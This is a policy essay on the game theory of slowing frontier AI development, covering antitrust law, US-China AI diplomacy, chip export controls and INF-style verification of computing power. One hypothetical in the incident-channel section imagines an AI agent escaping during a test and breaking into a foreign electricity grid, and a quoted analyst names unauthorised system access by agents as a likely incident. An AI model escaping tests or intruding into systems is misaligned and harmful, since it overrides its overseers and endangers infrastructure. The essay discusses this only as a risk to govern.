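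Game theory can't settle this dispute by looking at the companies alone. Members of an ordinary cartel are usually in a prisoner's dilemma, since they all profit from limiting output together but each would profit more by cheating. Like developers who fear a catastrophe, they prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition. But the effects on everyone else differ, because a cartel's customers pay more and get less, while a pact that prevented a catastrophe would protect them. If the danger turned out to be tiny, the pact would harm customers as a cartel does, even if its members had sincerely feared it.

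Exempting small companies from the rules would partly answer the complaint about newcomers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, which would spare small companies the paperwork. But a limit on speed could still hurt any company that grew large enough to challenge the leaders, because it would have to stop catching up. A fair pacing agreement would have to give followers some room to close the gap, and the leaders would like that much less than an agreement that preserved their lead.

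Other critics object mainly to who would be in charge. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and sees this as a reason not to let the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but propose their own way to structure safety talks. A critic can accept that the companies are in a real stag hunt and still object to letting them decide the outcome.

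### What competition law permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the motive. A joint pause by AI companies would take the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

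Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how antitrust risk depends on the way a pause is arranged. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the others pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a formal agreement, a court might find it illegal per se. If each company instead makes a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

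The companies might argue that safety justifies the restriction, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, after a professional association of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to this argument from AI developers, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

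That fear can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example with L = 45, the players are in a stag hunt because mutual restraint is worth 5 to each of them and racing alone is worth 4.5. If an agreement exposed each player to an expected legal cost of more than 0.5, mutual restraint would be worth less than racing alone, and the law would have given each player a reason to race even if the other held back.

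Antitrust law also penalises the behaviour that builds trust. Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties make a pause hold, but Felstead points out that they also prove an agreement exists. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Expressions of support may not amount to an agreement in law, but chief executives will probably now consult lawyers before publicly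 reassuring rivals.

The companies disagree on whether they need a waiver and how broad it should be. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not an agreement on speed, according to a report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

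Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the US antitrust authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. That would probably cover warnings about dangerous models, but not talks about release dates or the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. He would be right if they were in a harmony game. In a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, a company that expects its rivals to race has reason to be less careful than it would like.

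Some useful cooperation is possible without new legislation. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, much more favourably than a promise to slow down collectively. Joint research could also make a slower pace more attractive, as faster safety research does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Clearer guidance from the authorities would help too. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. But guidance binds only the authorities that issue it, so private plaintiffs and individual states could still sue.

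Congress could give AI companies firmer protection from antitrust law. According to Asianet Newsable, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting the companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill. As described, the Banks and Schiff proposal covers warnings, and agreements on the pace of development would remain as legally risky as before.

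Felstead would prefer a law that orders developers to stop when their models pass a dangerous threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In June, he thought no such law was imminent. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Neither bill would set a pace for the industry, so companies that wanted to slow down would still have to agree on a pace among themselves and take the legal risk.

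## How governments behave, and what each side believes

An American pact to slow down would leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba and every other Chinese developer unless Beijing agreed to one too. Amodei's third step, agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments, therefore depends mostly on the United States and China. Both governments want to lead in AI and say people must stay in control of it. But as with the companies, it matters whether each would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

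### American reasons to race

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the American position as a conscious decision not to regulate. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and to stop states from passing laws that conflict with a national strategy of "global AI dominance". The government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than one senior researcher earns at a top laboratory.

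In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on reviewing new models. Fortune (2026) reports that he told journalists the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead. In June, he signed a weaker version, which asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before release.

Trump's remarks in November fit more than one game. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, or super intelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) Anyone who believes this expects the winner to gain a very large advantage, which points to a prisoner's dilemma. Trump also said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That argument is about the cost of delay, which points to deadlock. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made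 a third argument, that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This reflects a fear of S, the payoff from holding back while the other side races.

Proof that China had stopped would remove only the last of these reasons. But press conferences are poor evidence of what a government would do, and Niall Ferguson reckons about half of Trump's public statements are bluffs. Trump also said that he and President Xi Jinping both want moderate safety rules.

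CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies met on 3 December to set deadlines for the voluntary White House accord, which six companies had signed on 29 September. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will stop them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

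None of these milestones concerns speed, and a company that missed one would face no legal penalty. The accord may still matter for a later treaty, because a government can't make promises to a rival about its own companies unless it knows what they are doing.

### Chips as protection and provocation

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power.

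The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 because it counts more advanced chips, each of which does the work of a little over two H100s. The limit is low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at its peak, so 750 of them running at 40% of that rate would need about 13 months to perform 10^25 calculations, the amount above which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

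The previous safeguard was much looser. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, Nvidia had told data centres earlier that month that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. If business is measured by the number of chips rented, a centre with 10,000 chips could have rented 4,900 to Chinese customers.

Beijing objected the next day, two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said Washington was stretching the idea of national security too far and had broken understandings between the two countries. He said China would take "necessary measures."

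The dispute resembles the security dilemma that Jervis described. Reducing China's supply of chips makes Americans who fear Chinese AI safer, but it makes Chinese officials who fear American AI less safe. By widening the gap between the two countries, chip controls may also push them towards what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, in which only the leader is willing to pause. So far, however, the US government has used its lead to justify going faster.

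Washington could also offer to relax chip controls in return for inspections. But *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip controls out of its September talks on AI incidents. Such a trade may also be losing value. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said this was because China is building its own supply, and guessed that China is many years behind. Once China can make enough good chips, an American offer to sell more will be worth little, and American export records will be less useful for estimating China's computing power.

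### Agreements about accidents and weapons

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other of serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to this a few days later in Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "SI" and the Chinese one to "AI". The two governments set up a channel for communicating about incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

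The United States and China still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and would probably need technical staff to handle the warnings.

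A channel like this could be useful to governments that intend to keep racing. Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese electricity grid. Both governments are better off if Beijing learns quickly that it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. A warning is more convincing if it comes before the victim notices the intrusion and includes enough technical detail to check, but those details could reveal how the developer's system works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects such information.

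Bessent described a wider aim on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could do more to help bring about a slowdown than the alerts. Two governments whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ tenfold can be in different games, and shared tests might bring those estimates closer.

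After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement. The Chinese account was more cautious. According to the state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. The Czech outlet Centrum.cz reports in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that China's Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, and that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge covers more kinds of operations, but neither side has explained how it would work. It might require a commander to approve every strike, or only the operation as a whole.

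How much each side can learn about the other from the pledge depends on how tempting it is to break. Generals may want a person in charge whatever the enemy does, because they don't trust the machines. In that case the game is harmony, and keeping the promise requires no sacrifice. If automatic decisions win battles, each side would gain by removing the person, and the other side couldn't see it happen. The American armed forces are meanwhile expanding their work on autonomous warfare. Frudd reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

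Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The two governments have agreed to talk about risk and warn each other of accidents, but these announcements do not limit how fast either develops AI.

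### Is China in the same race?

Chinese officials discuss loss of control over AI more readily than American officials do. A national safety framework that China revised in September 2025 lists it among the risks of AI, and Xi has now raised human control directly with Trump. But the published Chinese accounts of the two autumn summits support safety and dialogue without endorsing slowing frontier AI development. Beijing takes the danger seriously enough to mention it, but these accounts leave unclear what it would give up to reduce it.

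China's economic policy gives some support to Rendall and colleagues' view that the country is not yet racing to superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on spreading AI through factories, services and public administration, and aims for more than 70% use of new AI devices and agents by 2027. China could reach that target with models somewhat behind the best.

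Critics of a moratorium point to Chinese companies instead. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute's example of Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. DeepSeek's founder has also named AGI as his goal. These ambitions are serious, but Alibaba's data centres also serve its ordinary cloud customers, and a company's plan is not a state programme. Still, a government can adopt companies' goals later, and American policy also began with private companies.

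The chip controls make China's conduct hard for both sides of this dispute to interpret. A government that holds back out of caution can look the same from Washington as one that lacks the chips to go faster. McGuire says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, it might race harder once its own chips improved, and its present restraint would be a poor guide to what it would do as an equal.

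American officials who assume the worst may help to bring it about. Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this argument in 2018 in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of talking about a race, running one and somebody winning it. They argued that talk alone can do harm because it creates fear and makes it harder for rivals to discuss shared risks. If it leads to a real race, developers also have a reason to neglect safety.

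In the earlier stag hunt example with L = 60, a player should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 38% chance that its rival will too. Suppose Chinese officials put that chance at 50%, then lower their estimate to 30% after hearing American leaders promise to dominate AI. Racing becomes their best choice, even though the technology, the prize and the danger haven't changed. American officials who see China speed up will then feel that they were right.

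Rendall and colleagues collect examples of such talk in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". Some speakers also benefit from what they recommend. According to Niall Ferguson, Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, has raised more than $125 million in a year. It argues that AI rules would help China gain superiority.

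The best reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that people may talk about a race because there is one. If China were going to race regardless, softer language in Washington would not stop it, and an American government that believed its own soft language could end up with S, the payoff for holding back while the other side races. Their argument is also weak in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player races even if it trusts its rival. But the American missile build-up that followed Khrushchev's boasts shows that talk of a race can help drive one.

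### Fear of AI and trust in a rival

Pollsters have measured Americans' fear of AI far better than their trust in China to restrain it. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited by Roussel and colleagues, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. About 60% supported the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had proposed that year. In a later poll by the institute, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by Roussel and colleagues found similar results.

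Concern about AI crosses party lines. In a poll that Niall Ferguson cites, 76% of Americans and almost 80% of Trump voters thought AI needs regulation. Even among people aged 18 to 29, two-thirds told the *Economist* and YouGov they would prefer a slower pace. American voters therefore seem to want more restraint than their government does, though respondents didn't have to give anything up to say they wanted safer technology.

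Chinese opinion looks more favourable to AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and wealthy than the general population. The question also covers everyday products. Someone can like a chatbot and still fear superintelligence, so the difference doesn't show that the Chinese public would oppose a pause.

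Rendall and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 40% thought power-seeking AI systems were at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. The survey helps to estimate the danger, but it doesn't show whether the researchers' governments agree.

None of these questions covers what a country should do if its rival does not slow down. Pollsters could ask whether a country should slow down if the other side had verifiably done so, and whether it should if the other side had not. A yes to the first and a no to the second would indicate a stag hunt. Two yeses would indicate harmony, and two noes either a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. A third question, about how likely the other side is to keep a promise, would give an estimate of q. Officials' answers would matter more than the public's, but officials rarely answer such questions candidly.

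The two governments' recent dealings give each side reason to doubt that the other would keep an agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that restricted Nvidia B300 chips turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, a state-owned company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, says that China has exploited loopholes in export controls for years. Beijing says that the November chip rule broke an understanding. China never agreed to the export controls, so smuggling a chip does not breach an AI treaty, but American negotiators will probably remember it as a breach. The two governments do keep some agreements. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they agreed in September to extend their trade truce by two months. However, each can easily see the other's tariffs and respond within days.

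### A nuclear treaty and its inspectors

Niall Ferguson wants the superpowers to move quickly to a new détente based on AI arms control, and compares the present to the nuclear rivalry around 1960. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most instructive Cold War agreement on inspection. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

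Each side had a strong reason to sign. The Soviet Union had aimed its new SS-20 missiles at Western Europe, and the United States had answered with missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Both were less safe than before either had deployed these missiles, like two players who both defect and get P. A complete ban was also easier to check than a limit on their number, because finding a single missile would prove a breach.

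The two countries exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year, later reduced to 10, and they watched the gates of one factory in each country around the clock. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one in the banned SS-20, so American inspectors measured what came out and could X-ray some of the containers. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket plant in Utah.

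These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. American officials later explained that Russia had tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty could permit each kind of test, but combining them let Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States withdrew in August 2019. It also complained that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the same kind.

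The treaty lasted because both sides preferred it to their previous arms race, and because inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one. It failed after the inspections had ended, one side's incentives had changed, and an outsider had grown stronger. The United States withdrew five years after publicly accusing Russia of a breach. It could tolerate that delay because a few battalions of cruise missiles would not let Russia win outright. If AI is improving rapidly, a five-year breach would probably decide the race.

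### What inspectors could check today

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise. Some of the equipment AI depends on is easier to monitor than the software.

| Object | What outsiders can check | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many the few advanced factories produce and where they first ship them | Resale, smuggling and production in secret factories |
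| Data centres | The size, power supply and cooling of large sites, from satellite images and energy records | Who is using the chips and for what |
| Training runs | Little without access; records and repeated calculations if the developer allows it | Work on undeclared chips |
| Algorithms and finished models | The behaviour of models that the developer provides | Better training methods, copied models and models the developer withholds |

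Chips are the best starting point because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, many of them in Taiwan. Chips are harder to track once they are sold. One fits in a suitcase, and the B300s in China Telecom's data centre show that licences and paperwork aren't always enough to track them. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from how long it takes to exchange signals with known servers, but customers choose whether to install it. A treaty could require the software on every new chip, but older chips and those that China makes for itself would need a separate count.

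Large data centres are hard to hide because a site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs as much electricity as a city and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But from outside, inspectors couldn't reliably tell whether the site was training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk had a similar problem, since permitted and banned products looked alike, but they had an X-ray machine to tell them apart, and data centre inspectors would have no equivalent.

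Inspectors with access could verify more. A developer could save records of a training run at regular intervals, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen pieces of it on their own equipment and compare the results. If 2% of the pieces were false, inspectors who repeated 100 of them would have an 87% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.98^100). Researchers have worked on such methods, but rival states have yet to rely on them. The methods can also detect only lies about declared chips. The sample would not include a hidden cluster, so inspectors would first need an accurate count of chips.

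Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on computing power. If the computing needed for a given level of capability halved every year, after three years a developer within the limit could train a model that would once have needed eight times the limit. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or accept that it would only delay more capable models. The pledge on military AI is even harder to check, because an army could show inspectors a system that waits for human approval, then remove that step with a software update.

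Politics may be a greater obstacle than technology. The auditors under the White House accord will work for American companies, and the November chip rule gives American officials information about Chinese customers without giving Beijing anything in return. Under the INF Treaty, each side inspected the other, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived near the Utah plant for 13 years. An equivalent for AI would mean posting Chinese inspectors at American data centres and Americans at Chinese ones, where they might also learn how to build a better model. Inspectors could reduce that risk by using sealed equipment that reports only whether a run stayed within the limit, but both governments would first have to trust the equipment.
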